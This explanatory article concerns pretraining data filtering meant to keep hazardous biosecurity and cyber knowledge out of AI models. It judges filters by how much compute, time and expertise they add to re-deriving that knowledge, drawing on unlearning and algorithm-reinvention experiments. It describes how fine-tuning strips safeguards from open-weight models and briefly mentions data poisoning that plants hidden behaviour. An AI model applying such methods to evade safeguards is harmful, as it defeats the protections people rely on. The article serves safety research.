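# Filtering training data to make hazardous knowledge costly for AI models to derive

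## What does it mean to make hazardous knowledge expensive instead of unreachable?

Pretraining data filtering removes selected documents, or parts of documents, from the text an AI language model first learns from. Developers do it mainly for safety, to keep out hazardous knowledge, meaning information that would materially help someone cause mass harm. The theory is that a model that was never trained on this material has little to offer someone who wants to misuse it.

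Several companies already filter their training data. OpenAI wrote in the documentation of an open-weight model (one that anyone can download, run and alter) that it had filtered the training data, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge", as Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons?* (2025) reported. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has run its own filtering study. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot announced that it had removed cyber-related data from the training data for its Kimi K3.1 Pro model while keeping general coding skills, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*.

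A capable model may be able to reason its way to knowledge that was filtered out of its training data, so the filter may give weaker assurance than it seems to. One response is to judge a filter by how much compute, time, expertise and failed effort it adds to recovering the knowledge, rather than by whether it makes the knowledge unreachable.

### How a model learns, and what a filter takes away

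A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. In pretraining, a program splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and feeds them to the model. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The program then adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually comes next. It repeats this hundreds of billions of times.

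A model learns a fact that appears in many training documents because encoding it in the parameters improves the model's predictions. The model learns broader skills, such as algebra or the usual shape of a proof, in the same way. If developers remove the documents that contain a fact, nothing in training pushes the parameters to store it.

Developers can also try to suppress hazardous knowledge by training the finished model to refuse certain requests. This works badly for open-weight models, because anyone who holds the weights can train the model further on a smaller dataset of their own (fine-tuning). O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) note in *Deep Ignorance* that attackers can consistently undo existing safeguards within several hundred fine-tuning steps or fewer. Their work, a collaboration between the non-profit laboratory EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University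 of Oxford, is the most fully documented public example of a training-data filter.

The first stage is a keyword search. The team had a language model extract key terms from 24,453 papers on biology relevant to biological threats, which produced a list of about 6,000 terms. Software then searched every training document for these terms and passed any document with fewer than two of them without further checks. Roughly nine in ten documents passed this way. Because the search is plain string matching, it can cover more than 400 million documents with little compute.

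Keywords alone are a crude filter because they can flag harmless documents, such as a leaflet on hospital hygiene that mentions pathogens. The second stage is therefore a classifier, a small model that the team trained on 198,184 labelled documents to tell threat-related papers from ordinary biology and general text. It scores each flagged document, and the pipeline discards those that score above a threshold. Running the classifier took an estimated 0.83% of the computation used to train the main model.

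Discarding documents removes a lot of scientific text. To replace it, O'Brien and colleagues added documents that the keyword list had flagged and the classifier had cleared, which kept the share of scientific text about the same. Developers can combine the list, the classifier and replacement as they like. For most of pretraining, they skipped the classifier and discarded everything the list flagged, 8.42% of documents. In one version of the model, they used both stages, with replacement, on the last 50 billion tokens. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) describes filtering individual tokens, which can remove a passage from a textbook without discarding the whole book.

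These filters are meant to be narrow. The developer keeps general biology in the training data so that the model can still help a student or a doctor.

### Recall and derivation

A model recalls a fact when it produces one it stored during training. It derives a fact or method it did not store by reasoning from other knowledge, with or without tests.

Suppose a filter removed every document that states the quadratic formula but left the rest of algebra alone. An unfiltered model can write out the formula in one line when asked. The filtered model has to derive it from the rules for rearranging equations and the identity (x + p)² = x² + 2px + p². Starting from ax² + bx + c = 0, it can divide by a, move c/a to the right-hand side, and add (b/2a)² to both sides. The left side is now the square of x + b/2a. Taking the square root of both sides and solving for x gives x = (−b ± √(b² − 4ac)) /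 2a.

The second model has had to produce several times as much text, with a chance of a mistake at each line, and someone has to check the result by trying it on an equation with known roots. In algebra, that check takes seconds. If the missing item were the right dose of a medicine, a model might reason its way to a plausible number, but finding out whether the number was right could take a clinical trial.

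Derivation has become a practical concern with reasoning models, which write out a long reasoning trace before they answer. Researchers on unlearning, the attempt to delete knowledge from a model after training, now treat recall and derivation as separate targets. *REDaCT* (2026) defines the goal as keeping the forgotten information from being "revealed or indirectly reconstructed through reasoning traces". *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?* (2026) describes unlearning 20 well-known algorithms and then testing whether the models could come up with them again. For 9 of the 20 algorithms, all three models failed without hints.

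A filter acts directly on recall. Its effect on derivation is indirect: it leaves the model with a longer way to go.

### The argument

Put in steps, the case for judging filters by cost goes like this.

1. People once worked out the dangerous knowledge, starting from general science.
2. A good enough reasoner that has the same general science could work it out again.
3. A filter that leaves the model useful leaves general science in place.
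4. So the filter cannot promise that the knowledge is out of reach. It can still make the user pay for something that used to be free.

In a forum discussion of filtering in early 2026, one participant wrote that humans had already derived existing dangerous technologies once, so a sufficiently intelligent model could in principle derive them again from first principles, even without tools. An earlier commenter, replying to the announcement of the *Deep Ignorance* results in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* (O'Brien, 2026), argued that filtering removes explicit knowledge but does nothing to stop the model from reconstructing it. On this view, a developer could prevent reconstruction only by removing physics and chemistry wholesale or damaging the model's general ability to solve problems, because the model would rebuild harmful knowledge with the same abilities that make it useful.

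The inference from "people did it" to "a model could do it" is sound as a claim about possibility, but it supports less than it seems to. The people who did it had laboratories, colleagues, money and often decades, and they learned much of what they knew from measurement rather than thought. A model with only text to work from may not be able to repeat the measurements. The inference is strongest for mathematics and algorithms, which depend almost entirely on thought, and weakest where the missing item is an empirical detail that nobody could have guessed. The commenter under O'Brien's post conceded something similar, saying that reconstruction resembles innovation, and that language models had been poor at innovation and might conceivably stay poor at it. The worry was that a filter that works against today's models might fail against more capable ones.

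Another participant in the 2026 discussion suspected that it is disproportionately harder for a model to reason its way to something when the whole pattern is missing from what it learned. If that is right, it supports the argument that filtering makes hazardous knowledge more difficult to derive. The model could still derive it, as in the second step of the argument, but only through a long chain of reasoning.

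The fourth step concerns what a user needs to get hazardous knowledge from a model. Before filtering, a single question was enough. Afterwards, the user needs compute for long reasoning, time to wait for it, and repeated attempts, because many will go wrong. The user also needs enough expertise to tell a correct derivation from a fluent wrong one. Filters are most often meant to stop novices, who are the least likely to have that expertise. The argument doesn't establish how much compute, time, or expertise is needed. It also doesn't establish that anyone would have to derive the knowledge, since a user who can find the missing text can paste it into the prompt.

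### Two standards for a filter

A developer might claim that a model cannot produce a piece of hazardous knowledge, just as nobody can read a letter whose only copy has been burned, however much time or money they spend. A developer might instead claim that producing the knowledge takes more time or money than the people we worry about can or will spend. Bicycle locks offer this second kind of protection. Owners buy them knowing that a thief with a power tool can cut them, because most thieves don't carry power tools and the few who do would rather take a better bicycle.

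The claim that a model cannot derive a piece of hazardous knowledge concerns the model alone. One successful derivation refutes it, and no number of failures proves it. The claim that the knowledge is expensive to derive also depends on the attacker, their budget, and the date, since prices change. That makes it more complicated to state, but possible to test. A thousand failed attempts, for example, give evidence about how many attempts a derivation is likely to take.

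### Where the cost standard comes from

Security researchers have long made this distinction. In a wartime memorandum on secret codes, the mathematician Claude Shannon (1945) separated the problem of "theoretical secrecy," whether anyone could solve a code given unlimited time, from that of "practical secrecy," how to make a solvable code difficult to solve. A filter that leaves general science in the training data can offer only something like practical secrecy.

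The effort needed to get around a protection is usually called its work factor, a term that computing took from physical security. In 1975, the computer scientists Saltzer and Schroeder published *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, which listed design principles that people still cite. It added two more suggested by analysts of physical security, one of which was the work factor. The paper advised designers to compare the effort of getting around a protection with the resources of a potential attacker. Its example of a four-letter password shows how the adequacy of a protection depends on who is attacking it. There are 26⁴, or 456,976, possible passwords. Assuming ten seconds a try, an attacker typing each one at a terminal would need about 53 days of nonstop work to try them all. An attacker with a computer that tests a million passwords a second would need less than half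 a second.

They wrote, though, that the work factor applies "only imperfectly to computer systems". The work needed to defeat many computer protections can't be calculated directly, because a systematic attack on them may be logically impossible. Attackers can defeat these protections only through indirect strategies, such as waiting for a hardware failure or searching for a mistake in the implementation, and it is very hard to estimate how long these will take.

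The caveat applies well to filtering. Part of the problem does resemble guessing a password, because one can count attempts and estimate the effort they take. But unlike a search through a password list, a derivation has no known length, is not certain to reach the answer, and does not confirm a correct result the way a lock does by opening. An attacker may also find an easier route that nobody thought to count, and Saltzer and Schroeder thought that this kind of search was hard to estimate.

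Looking back at the 1975 principles, Richard E. Smith (2012) attributed their doubts about the work factor to the attacks of the 1970s, which often exploited flaws and did not seem to involve systematic trial and error. By 2012, he wrote, most analysts had embraced the work factor, and experience with other kinds of vulnerability had let them apply it more widely. He also warned that work factors for different kinds of attack often can't be compared directly. Guessing an encryption key and scanning a network for a weak server are both trial-and-error searches, but they take very different amounts of effort. Comparing the effort of reasoning back to a missing fact with the effort of fine-tuning it back in would probably run into the same difficulty.

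### Who has talked about filtering in terms of cost

Few people have fully stated the idea that filtering should make hazardous knowledge expensive instead of unreachable. It is mostly implicit in work on tamper resistance, which measures how much fine-tuning it takes to undo a safeguard in an open-weight model. O'Brien and colleagues report that their filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of relevant text. An attacker has to obtain and pay for those steps and tokens, so this implies a cost, though not a specific price. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, the blog post that accompanies the paper, comes closer to stating the idea. The team distinguishes resistance from robustness, does not expect filtering to withstand an unlimited amount of good data, and hopes that "resistance is sufficient for data-scarce actors". This is effectively a work factor,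 since it describes a barrier and a class of attacker without enough data to overcome it.

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* gives the most explicit number. It reports that filtering out medical knowledge, a harmless stand-in for hazardous knowledge, caused a 7,000-fold compute slowdown for its largest models. This figure refers to training compute, so it measures how much the filter sets back what a model learns, not how much compute a model would need to recover the knowledge by reasoning.

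The online essay *On excluding dangerous information from training* argues that a model trained without dangerous information would have to be capable enough to find it, for instance on the internet, or strong enough to "invent" the dangerous capabilities itself. Its author expects both abilities to arrive later than the risks in question, so excluding the information could delay those risks. Here, making knowledge expensive means delaying models' access to it, with the delay measured in years, rather than increasing the computation needed to derive it.

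O'Brien has since moved towards seeing the barrier as temporary too, and is more worried about it. Writing in autumn 2026, he worried that his own paper had been too optimistic and that companies were treating filtering as a robust solution. Aggressive filtering "may work for a time", he wrote, but won't keep working as models improve. He thinks a robust safeguard would have to stop an open-weight model from learning the target knowledge later or reasoning about it when someone supplies it, and he doubts that scaling up known techniques will achieve this.

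## What does a derivation cost, and how can the cost be counted?

Someone who uses a filtered model to derive a missing fact spends compute, time and expertise, most of each on failed attempts. A short formula combines the three, and it works well for some kinds of knowledge and badly for others.

### The four costs

Inference compute is the computation a model uses to answer, excluding what was used to train it. Companies usually charge by the token for hosted models, which people can use only through the developer's servers. Someone who runs an open-weight model pays for hardware and electricity instead. *Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) estimates the compute cost of an attempt by multiplying the average number of tokens by the current price and adding any fees for outside tools. Derivations are expensive on this measure because the model writes so much, and text it writes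 can cost up to 100 times as much as stored text it rereads, according to *h1* (Moalla, Rammal and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system for proving theorems.

The user has to wait while a model works, and spending more money doesn't reliably shorten the wait. *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* (2026) reports the cost of having six models each play 68 rounds of a guessing game, a project held up by time rather than money. The most expensive model cost about $121 and finished in 3.9 hours, while one that cost $70 took more than 25 hours.

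A hundred separate one-hour attempts take an hour if they run in parallel, and they use the same compute as they would one after another. But parallel attempts can't speed up a test that has to wait for something to grow or decay, or a single long chain of reasoning, which some derivations need. In the work of Moalla and colleagues, a single successful attempt ran for as long as 95 hours.

Expertise is harder to price. Erol and colleagues estimate its cost from the qualifications a problem requires, the time a qualified person would take, and that person's hourly pay. The user must either hire such a person or have spent years becoming one. Hiring is riskier for someone with harmful aims, because the expert may ask what the work is for.

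An expert can save a lot of compute by pointing the model in a promising direction and discarding bad answers early. In *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, step-by-step hints were enough for two of the three models to recover all 20 of the suppressed algorithms at least once. Replacing expertise with compute is much harder. A novice with money can buy a thousand answers but can't pick out the right one without an expert's judgement or an automated check.

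Failed attempts can be measured by the resources they use, which include compute and time, and often an expert's attention or laboratory materials. On a hosted model, each failed attempt is also another request that the developer might notice. Security researchers count failures in the same way in attack trees, which are diagrams of the steps that lead to an attacker's goal. The probabilistic version in *Cost-damage analysis of attack trees* (2023) includes the resources the attacker uses on a step whether or not the step works.

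### The expected cost of a first success

Suppose that generating one answer costs c, checking it costs v, and each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. Let N be the average number of attempts up to and including the first success. The user always makes one attempt, and with probability 1 − p has to start again, so N = 1 + (1 − p)N. Solving this gives N = 1/p. The expected cost of a first success is therefore

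(c + v) / p.

Filtering mainly raises c, because deriving a fact takes more text than recalling it, and lowers p, because a derivation can go wrong in more places. It doesn't change v much, since testing an answer costs the same wherever the answer came from.

Suppose a filtered model uses $20 of compute on each attempt to derive a missing item and succeeds 1% of the time. If the item is an algorithm that the user can test on a laptop for free, the expected cost is 20 / 0.01 = $2,000. If the item is instead the temperature at which a medicine keeps longest, and each check is a laboratory test that costs $5,000, the expected cost is 5,020 / 0.01 = $502,000. The model uses $2,000 of compute in both cases, and the other $500,000 in the second case is for laboratory tests.

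When answers are expensive to check, a filter can be a serious obstacle even if the model's reasoning is cheap, because each wrong answer the user takes seriously means paying for another test. Free compute would only reduce the total to $500,000, so falling inference prices alone would not remove the barrier. When checking is free, the barrier consists entirely of the cost of compute.

The actual cost can differ widely from the expected cost. At a success rate of 1% per attempt, the user has an even chance of succeeding within 69 attempts, but about a 37% chance of failing 100 times in a row. Someone with $400 can afford 20 attempts at the algorithm, which gives an 18% chance of success, but can't afford one test of the medicine.

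### How much checking costs in practice

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI study, compared AI models with experienced professionals on 220 tasks from ordinary office work. An expert took 404 minutes on average to do a task, worth $361 in wages. GPT-5 did it for about 76 cents, 474 times less. But an expert also needed 109 minutes, worth $86, to judge the result, and preferred GPT-5's version to the human one only 39% of the time. Putting these figures into the formula gives (0.76 + 86) / 0.39, or about $222 for each success. That makes GPT-5 1.63 times cheaper than the expert, rather than 474 times, and checking accounts for about 99% of the cost.

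The older GPT-4o was cheaper still per attempt, but won only 12.5% of the time. When Patwardhan and colleagues included the cost of checking its work, using it cost nearly twice as much as having the expert do the job. These figures probably understate how useful the models are, since the graders considered many of the losing versions usable. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) calculates that even if a model produced its drafts instantly, this way of working would be at most about 3.7 times faster than the unaided expert, because somebody would still have to spend the 109 minutes checking.

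Other checks cost very little. *HYPE-EDIT-1* (2026), a benchmark for image editing, allows 20 seconds of human inspection per picture at $50 an hour, or about 28 cents.

Checking takes the least effort when a program can do it. Mathematicians can write a theorem in Lean, a formal language, and a computer will verify a proposed proof line by line. The system in *h1* keeps a model working on a proof until an external validator accepts it or the budget runs out. With it, GPT-5.2 solved the hardest problem of the 2025 Putnam, an undergraduate mathematics competition, for $81.52. A user who couldn't follow a line of the proof would still know it was valid, so compute can replace a good deal of expertise here.

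A checking program can't replace all of a user's expertise, because it only checks the statement that someone wrote down. While working through a collection of formalised conjectures, Moalla and colleagues' system produced short disproofs of several entries, including the Poincaré conjecture, which mathematicians proved two decades ago. The system could disprove that entry because the person who formalised it had left out a hypothesis. Writing the right test takes knowledge of what the right answer should look like, and a user who is missing the answer may be missing that too. Epoch AI, a research institute that runs mathematics benchmarks, uses a program to check each solution to its collection of open problems, but doesn't count a solution on its main chart until a mathematician has confirmed it (*About FrontierMath*, 2026).

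### Where the formula fails

The weakest assumption is that attempts are independent. A filter leaves the same gap in the model every time, so if the derivation depends on an idea that the model never comes up with, every attempt will fail. Then p is zero, and Erol and colleagues treat the cost as infinite. *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?* reports a similar result. When one model received feedback on its failures from a stronger model, its average success rate rose from 20.5% to 36.6%, but it still recovered only 10 of the 20 algorithms. The feedback helped only with algorithms that the model could already sometimes find.

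But no number of failed trials can show that p is exactly zero. The researchers ran 128 trials for each algorithm. If all 128 fail, the usual 95% confidence limit still allows a success rate of up to about 2.3%, or one success in about 43 attempts. So a user can't tell from these failures whether the cost is infinite or only about 43 times the price of an attempt.

A budget limit creates the same ambiguity. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) gave five AI systems 68 open mathematical problems and $300 for each. The best system, GPT-6 Astra, solved 3% of them. By the end of October 2026, 17 of the problems had been solved by one source or another, according to Epoch AI (2026). The failures at $300 were good evidence of what the systems could do on that budget, but they didn't show much about whether the problems were out of reach.

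A second difficulty is that p differs between items, so an average over many items can mislead. Suppose a model derives half of a set of facts 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. The average success rate is 50%, which suggests that a derivation takes two attempts. But a user usually wants one particular fact. If the first attempt fails, there is a 90% chance that the fact is one of the hard ones, which take ten attempts on average. *The Retry Tax* (Huang, 2026) found this pattern in a coding agent's records of 500 programming tasks. Allowing four attempts instead of one raised the share of completed tasks from 59.7% to 70.0%, and the cost per completed task from $0.70 to $1.32. The few extra tasks completed on the fourth attempt cost about $10 each.

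*More Bang for the Buck* (2026) shows mathematically that, for large numbers of attempts, the unsolved share of problems falls only as a power of the number of attempts if enough of the problems have a success rate close to zero. If the share falls as one over the square root of the number of attempts, for example, a user has to make four times as many attempts to halve it. An average success rate over a test set therefore tends to understate how many attempts the hardest problems take, and a developer may care most about those.

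The formula also depends on what counts as one attempt, which researchers define differently. Moalla and colleagues note that one theorem-proving system allows up to 16 plan revisions per attempt, while another allows 50 rounds of work. They also found that extending one attempt can be cheaper than starting again. On five open problems, a single long attempt by their system solved more problems than three attempts by a comparable agent did, at a lower average cost per success. A study that gives a filtered model many short attempts may therefore overestimate what a patient user would have to pay.

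### Chains of steps

Most derivations have several steps, and the success rates of the steps multiply. Suppose a derivation has ten steps and an unfiltered model gets each one right 90% of the time. It completes the derivation about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). If filtering lowers the rate to 60% per step, the model completes the derivation only about 0.6% of the time (0.6¹⁰), so a one-third drop in the success rate of each step makes the derivation about 58 times less likely to succeed.

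That holds if the user can check only the final result. If the user can check every step and redo the ones that fail, the work for each step adds instead of multiplying. The filtered model then needs 10 / 0.6, or about 17 steps' worth of work, against about 11 for the unfiltered one, so the filter multiplies the work by 1.5 instead of 58. Mathematical derivations often allow this kind of checking, but in a long laboratory procedure an early mistake may become apparent only at the end.

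### Without a reliable check

At a success rate of 1%, a hundred attempts will contain one correct answer on average, but a user who has no way to check the answers can't tell which one it is. Taking the most common answer doesn't help if the model keeps making the same mistake. Dividing c by p still gives the average cost of producing a correct answer, but not the cost of identifying it.

An imperfect test of a model's answers is better than none, but it helps less when the model is rarely right. Suppose a test accepts every correct answer and 5% of incorrect ones. If the model is right 1% of the time, only about one in six of the answers that pass will be correct, because there are so many more wrong answers to let through. If the model is right 90% of the time, more than 99% of the answers that pass will be correct. Filtering that lowers a model's accuracy therefore also makes derivation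 harder by requiring the user to have a better test. Expert judgment is an imperfect test too. In *GDPval*, two experts comparing the same pieces of work agreed only 71% of the time.

Slow checks are also a problem because the formula assumes that the user learns whether one attempt worked before paying for the next. Huang notes that the costs change if the result comes late. If a test takes a month and the success rate is 1%, testing one answer at a time would take over eight years on average. The user could run many tests at once, but would then pay for some that turn out to be unnecessary.

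### The cost multiplier

The cost multiplier is the cost of reaching a result with a filtered model divided by the cost with an unfiltered one. It can mislead when used alone, though it seems the natural way to express what a filter achieves.

If the unfiltered model in the invented example answers for 10 cents and is right 90% of the time, its expected cost with free checks is about 11 cents. The filtered model costs $2,000, so the multiplier is about 18,000. With the $5,000 laboratory test, the unfiltered model costs about $5,556 and the filtered one $502,000, so the multiplier is only about 90. The filter looks 200 times weaker, even though its total cost has risen from an amount a determined hobbyist could afford to one they could not.

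The multiplier fell because the test dominates the cost for both models. It therefore has to be read alongside the actual cost, which has to be compared with the attacker's budget. An attacker will also take the cheapest route available, which may not be a derivation. Erol and colleagues account for this in their measure by taking the lowest cost among all available models and a human expert.

Measuring the multiplier also requires an unfiltered twin of the filtered model, the same size and trained in the same way on the same data plus whatever the filter removed. Comparing the filtered model with a larger or better-trained one would make the filter look stronger than it is. Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026), in *TARE*, argue for this kind of control in research on data poisoning, in which an attacker plants documents in the training data to give a model a hidden behaviour. They found that some defences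 appeared to improve a model's accuracy only because the poisoned model had been badly trained. Running the same defences on an unpoisoned twin revealed this.

Even when a multiplier is measured fairly, whether the barrier is high enough also depends on the attacker's resources. Suppose that a poisoning attack needs 250 planted documents to reach the training data. A filter that catches 90% of them forces the attacker to plant 2,500, a multiplier of ten. That stops someone who can place only a few hundred documents but barely slows someone who can publish thousands automatically. The units also matter. The 7,000-fold slowdown from filtering medical knowledge is measured in training compute, whereas the effort needed to derive a missing fact has to be counted in attempts, tests and hours.

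## What have experiments shown about reasoning back to missing knowledge?

The expected cost of a derivation depends heavily on the success rate. Nobody can calculate that rate in advance, so researchers have to measure it by removing knowledge from a model and counting how often the model works it out again. Some have done this with textbook algorithms, and others have trained models only on text written up to a certain year. Both kinds of experiment come fairly close to reproducing a pretraining data filter.

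### Twenty missing algorithms

*Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?* gives the most direct measurement of whether models can reason back to missing knowledge. Training a model from scratch on data filtered to exclude the algorithms would have cost too much, so the researchers used unlearning to suppress one algorithm at a time in three already trained open-weight models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. Qwen3-4B-Thinking and Gemma-4-12B are reasoning models, and Qwen3-4B-Instruct is not.

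The researchers first fine-tuned each model on about 3,000 examples that answered questions about the algorithm with some form of "I don't know". They then repeatedly asked the model the same 40 to 60 questions about the algorithm, and it wrote 16 answers each time. A separate model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, graded the answers, and the training rewarded readable ones that revealed nothing about the algorithm. The researchers also mixed in about 20,000 ordinary coding and mathematics examples to preserve the model's general ability. On new test questions, the three models revealed nothing about the missing algorithm 90% to 96% of the time on average.

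For each algorithm, the researchers wrote a programming task that required the missing algorithm or something equivalent. The task for Dijkstra's algorithm, for example, is to write a program that finds the shortest route from one point to every other in a network whose links have different lengths. The program's running time can grow no faster than roughly the square of the number of points. The researchers asked for a new method without naming Dijkstra's algorithm.

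The model can run code while it works. When it submits a program, a test suite checks the answers and the running time. If the program fails, a second copy of the same unlearned model explains why, without giving the solution, and the first copy tries again. Each trial allows up to 20 rounds. The researchers ran 128 trials for each algorithm at each of three hint levels: no hint, a sentence or two about the general approach, or a step-by-step description of the whole algorithm in ordinary language.

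Before unlearning, the two reasoning models could solve almost all the tasks. Afterwards, without hints, Gemma-4-12B recovered 11 of the 20 algorithms at least once, Qwen3-4B-Thinking recovered 10 and Qwen3-4B-Instruct recovered 6. The two Qwen models recovered nothing that Gemma missed, so no model recovered the other nine.

Difficulty predicts most of this. The researchers used ratings from Luogu, a website for competitive programmers, as a rough guide. The models recovered 11 of the 12 algorithms in the easier bands and none of the six in the harder ones. (The remaining two had no rating, and no model recovered either of them.)

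The only easy algorithm the models missed was the Boyer–Moore majority vote, which finds the item that makes up more than half of a list. It reads the list once, keeping a single candidate and a counter that goes up when the next item matches the candidate and down when it doesn't. The program is only a few lines long, but the models didn't produce it in any of the 384 trials without hints. Qwen3-4B-Thinking wrote it every time when given the step-by-step description, so it could evidently write the code but was missing the idea.

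### What a hint is worth

The table shows some of the results for Qwen3-4B-Thinking as the expected number of attempts. It lists "more than 40" where the model failed all 128 trials.

| Algorithm | No hint | High-level hint | Step-by-step hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dijkstra (shortest routes from one point) | 1.8 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Bellman–Ford (the same, allowing negative lengths) | 4.4 | 2.4 | 1.0 |
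| Prim (cheapest network joining all points) | more than 40 | 9.8 | 1.0 |
| KMP (finding a phrase in a text) | more than 40 | 6.4 | 1.8 |
| Stoer–Wagner (cheapest way to cut a network in two) | more than 40 | 6.8 | 4.4 |
| Pollard's rho (finding a factor of a number) | more than 40 | more than 40 | 1.3 |
| Strassen (multiplying matrices with fewer multiplications) | more than 40 | more than 40 | 4.0 |
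| Hierholzer (a route that uses every link once) | more than 40 | more than 40 | 21 |

For KMP, the model succeeded in 56% of trials with the step-by-step hint and 16% with the high-level hint. If each attempt by such a small model cost five cents (an invented figure), a success would cost the user about 9 cents on average with the step-by-step hint and 32 cents with the high-level hint. Without a hint, it would cost at least $2, still a trivial amount. Even a success rate of one in a thousand would mean only $50. Needing many attempts is therefore a substantial barrier only if the success rate is far lower than 128 trials can detect, or if checking each attempt costs money.

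The step-by-step hints contain nearly the whole answer. For Strassen's algorithm, the hint lists all seven products the program must compute, so success shows that the model can turn a description of the algorithm into code. A user who has that description has already found the missing knowledge elsewhere and doesn't need the model to derive it.

The high-level hints are closer to the help an expert could give by suggesting a direction. They raised the average success rate by only 5 to 9 percentage points, depending on the model, and each model recovered three more algorithms than without help. But the effect on individual algorithms was sometimes very large. For example, Qwen3-4B-Instruct never recovered Bellman–Ford without help but did so in 84% of trials with the hint.

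In other cases, the hint made no difference. The hint for Strassen's algorithm suggests dividing each matrix into quarters and using fewer than eight multiplications. No model succeeded with it in 128 trials, because the hard part is finding the particular seven products, which the hint leaves out.

Whether compute can replace expertise therefore depends on which knowledge is missing. For Bellman–Ford, a user of Qwen3-4B-Thinking without the expert's hint would need about two extra attempts. For KMP and Prim, the user would need at least 30 more, and the experiment can't show whether any number of attempts would make up for the missing hint. For Strassen, a general hint isn't enough, so the user needs an expert who already knows the answer.

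### Longer attempts and more attempts

When the researchers removed the explanations of failed programs, the models' outputs got shorter from round to round and contained fewer new ideas, which the paper calls "thought collapse". In one trial, Qwen3-4B-Thinking kept submitting the Bellman–Ford algorithm, which was too slow for the task. By the tenth round, it had concluded that the task's time limit must be wrong, and it submitted the same program again.

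Qwen3-4B-Thinking's average success rate rose by about 10 percentage points when it received explanations from a copy of itself, compared with 16 when it received feedback from the stronger model. Neither helped it recover any additional algorithms.

Extra rounds also did little to widen the range of what the models found. Over 128 trials, Qwen3-4B-Thinking found nothing new after the first round, and the other models generally needed no more than five. The researchers suggest that a trial's success depends strongly on the model's initial direction, and that later rounds mostly refine it. If so, starting again is a better use of compute than continuing, and fresh starts can run in parallel.

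Moalla and colleagues found the opposite in theorem proving, but their system used a much stronger model and had a proof checker to guide it. The models in the algorithm experiment had a context window of 32,000 tokens, which leaves little room for a long investigation. The most efficient way to use compute probably depends on the model and on how much it can learn from a failure about what to try next.

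The experiment's success rates may understate what a user could get. For the majority-vote task, Gemma-4-12B submitted a program that picks 64 positions in the list in a fixed pseudorandom order and counts how often each item it finds there occurs. The program passed the tests, but the researchers rejected it on manual review because someone could construct a list that defeats it. They were right to reject it, since they were asking whether models can reinvent a particular algorithm. But the program would work for almost any list a user is likely to have, and someone who only wants a result would be satisfied with a different method.

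### Deriving or remembering

The researchers also tried leaving the models' parameters unchanged and only blocking the tokens that begin an algorithm's name, so that a model couldn't write "Dijkstra" while reasoning. Success rates fell by an average of 23 percentage points across four reasoning models, even though the knowledge was still in them. Qwen3-4B-Thinking's success rate fell to zero on four algorithms, including Strassen's. Some of the drop may be a side effect, because the blocked tokens also occur in ordinary reasoning, and scores on a standard mathematics test fell by six points.

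The two larger models of the four, with 27 and 31 billion parameters, did better. They succeeded at least 31% of the time on each of the four tasks that the smallest model couldn't solve. Larger models may reason better, or they may just be able to recall the same memory without the name. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, because no knowledge had been removed from the models.

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) describes a similar dependence on names in a 20-billion-parameter open-weight model. The researchers asked the model which of two rival explanations, such as Einstein's and Lorentz's accounts of moving bodies, was a reinterpretation. It chose correctly in 87% of trials when the explanations had their usual names, but in only 48% when the researchers replaced the names and kept the statistics on how well each explanation fitted, where guessing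 would have given 50%. The researchers concluded that the model seemed to be recalling the answers instead of judging them.

The results for individual cases are less clear-cut. The model got the Einstein case right every time, with or without names. It also did well on two invented cases when they had names (83%). It had presumably never read about these, so the names may have carried clues. With only five cases and twelve repeats of each, the test is better evidence of a problem with such experiments than of a limit on what models can do. To measure derivation, researchers have to make sure that the model isn't recognising a famous story.

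### From unlearning to filtering

*Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?* treats its success rates as an approximate upper bound on the models' ability to innovate, because unlearning may leave traces that help. After unlearning Dijkstra's algorithm, Qwen3-4B-Thinking still revealed something about it 28% of the time on test questions. It recovered the algorithm in 56% of trials, and some of those successes may have been recall. Filtering would remove more, because the model would never have seen the thousands of programs that use the algorithm and would have had less practice with similar ideas.

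There is also reason to think a filtered model would do better, because unlearning may have taught the model to avoid the right idea, which filtering would not do. The unlearning targeted derivation as well as recall. Its grading instructions for Dijkstra's algorithm counted any correct statement of the central mechanism as a leak, even if the model presented it as a fresh derivation, and penalised answers that suggested using Prim's algorithm for shortest routes. In one failed trial, Qwen3-4B-Thinking thought of handling points in order of their current distance, which is the key to Dijkstra's algorithm, but dropped the idea because "that's for Prim's algorithm".

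The researchers tried to prevent this by keeping the programming tasks out of the unlearning data, and they point out that the models performed well with step-by-step hints. That shows the models could still implement the algorithm when someone described it, but not that they were equally able to propose it themselves.

Unlearning also caused some general damage. After unlearning the inverse Burrows–Wheeler transform (a step in decompressing text), Gemma-4-12B's score on the mathematics test fell from 82% to 46%. But this damage doesn't fully explain why the models failed to recover the algorithm, because Qwen3-4B-Thinking also failed after the same unlearning, even though it kept nearly all of its mathematical ability.

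These biases shift the results in opposite directions, and nobody has measured their sizes. The researchers used small models and ran the unlearning only once for each model and algorithm, so they don't know how much the results would vary between runs. The findings therefore show that a model can fail to work out missing ideas even when it has all the surrounding skills, but the exact success rates can't be applied to a large model with filtered training data.

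### Models that have read only old text

Researchers can also filter by date, training a model from scratch only on text from before the knowledge existed. Because the model never sees the later material, they don't have to suppress anything afterwards.

Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, describe the largest model they know of that was trained only on old text. It has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931, including books, newspapers, patents and scientific journals. They hope to eventually use models like this to test whether an AI could arrive at inventions made after its training data ends. They cite Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who asked whether a model with a 1911 cutoff could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

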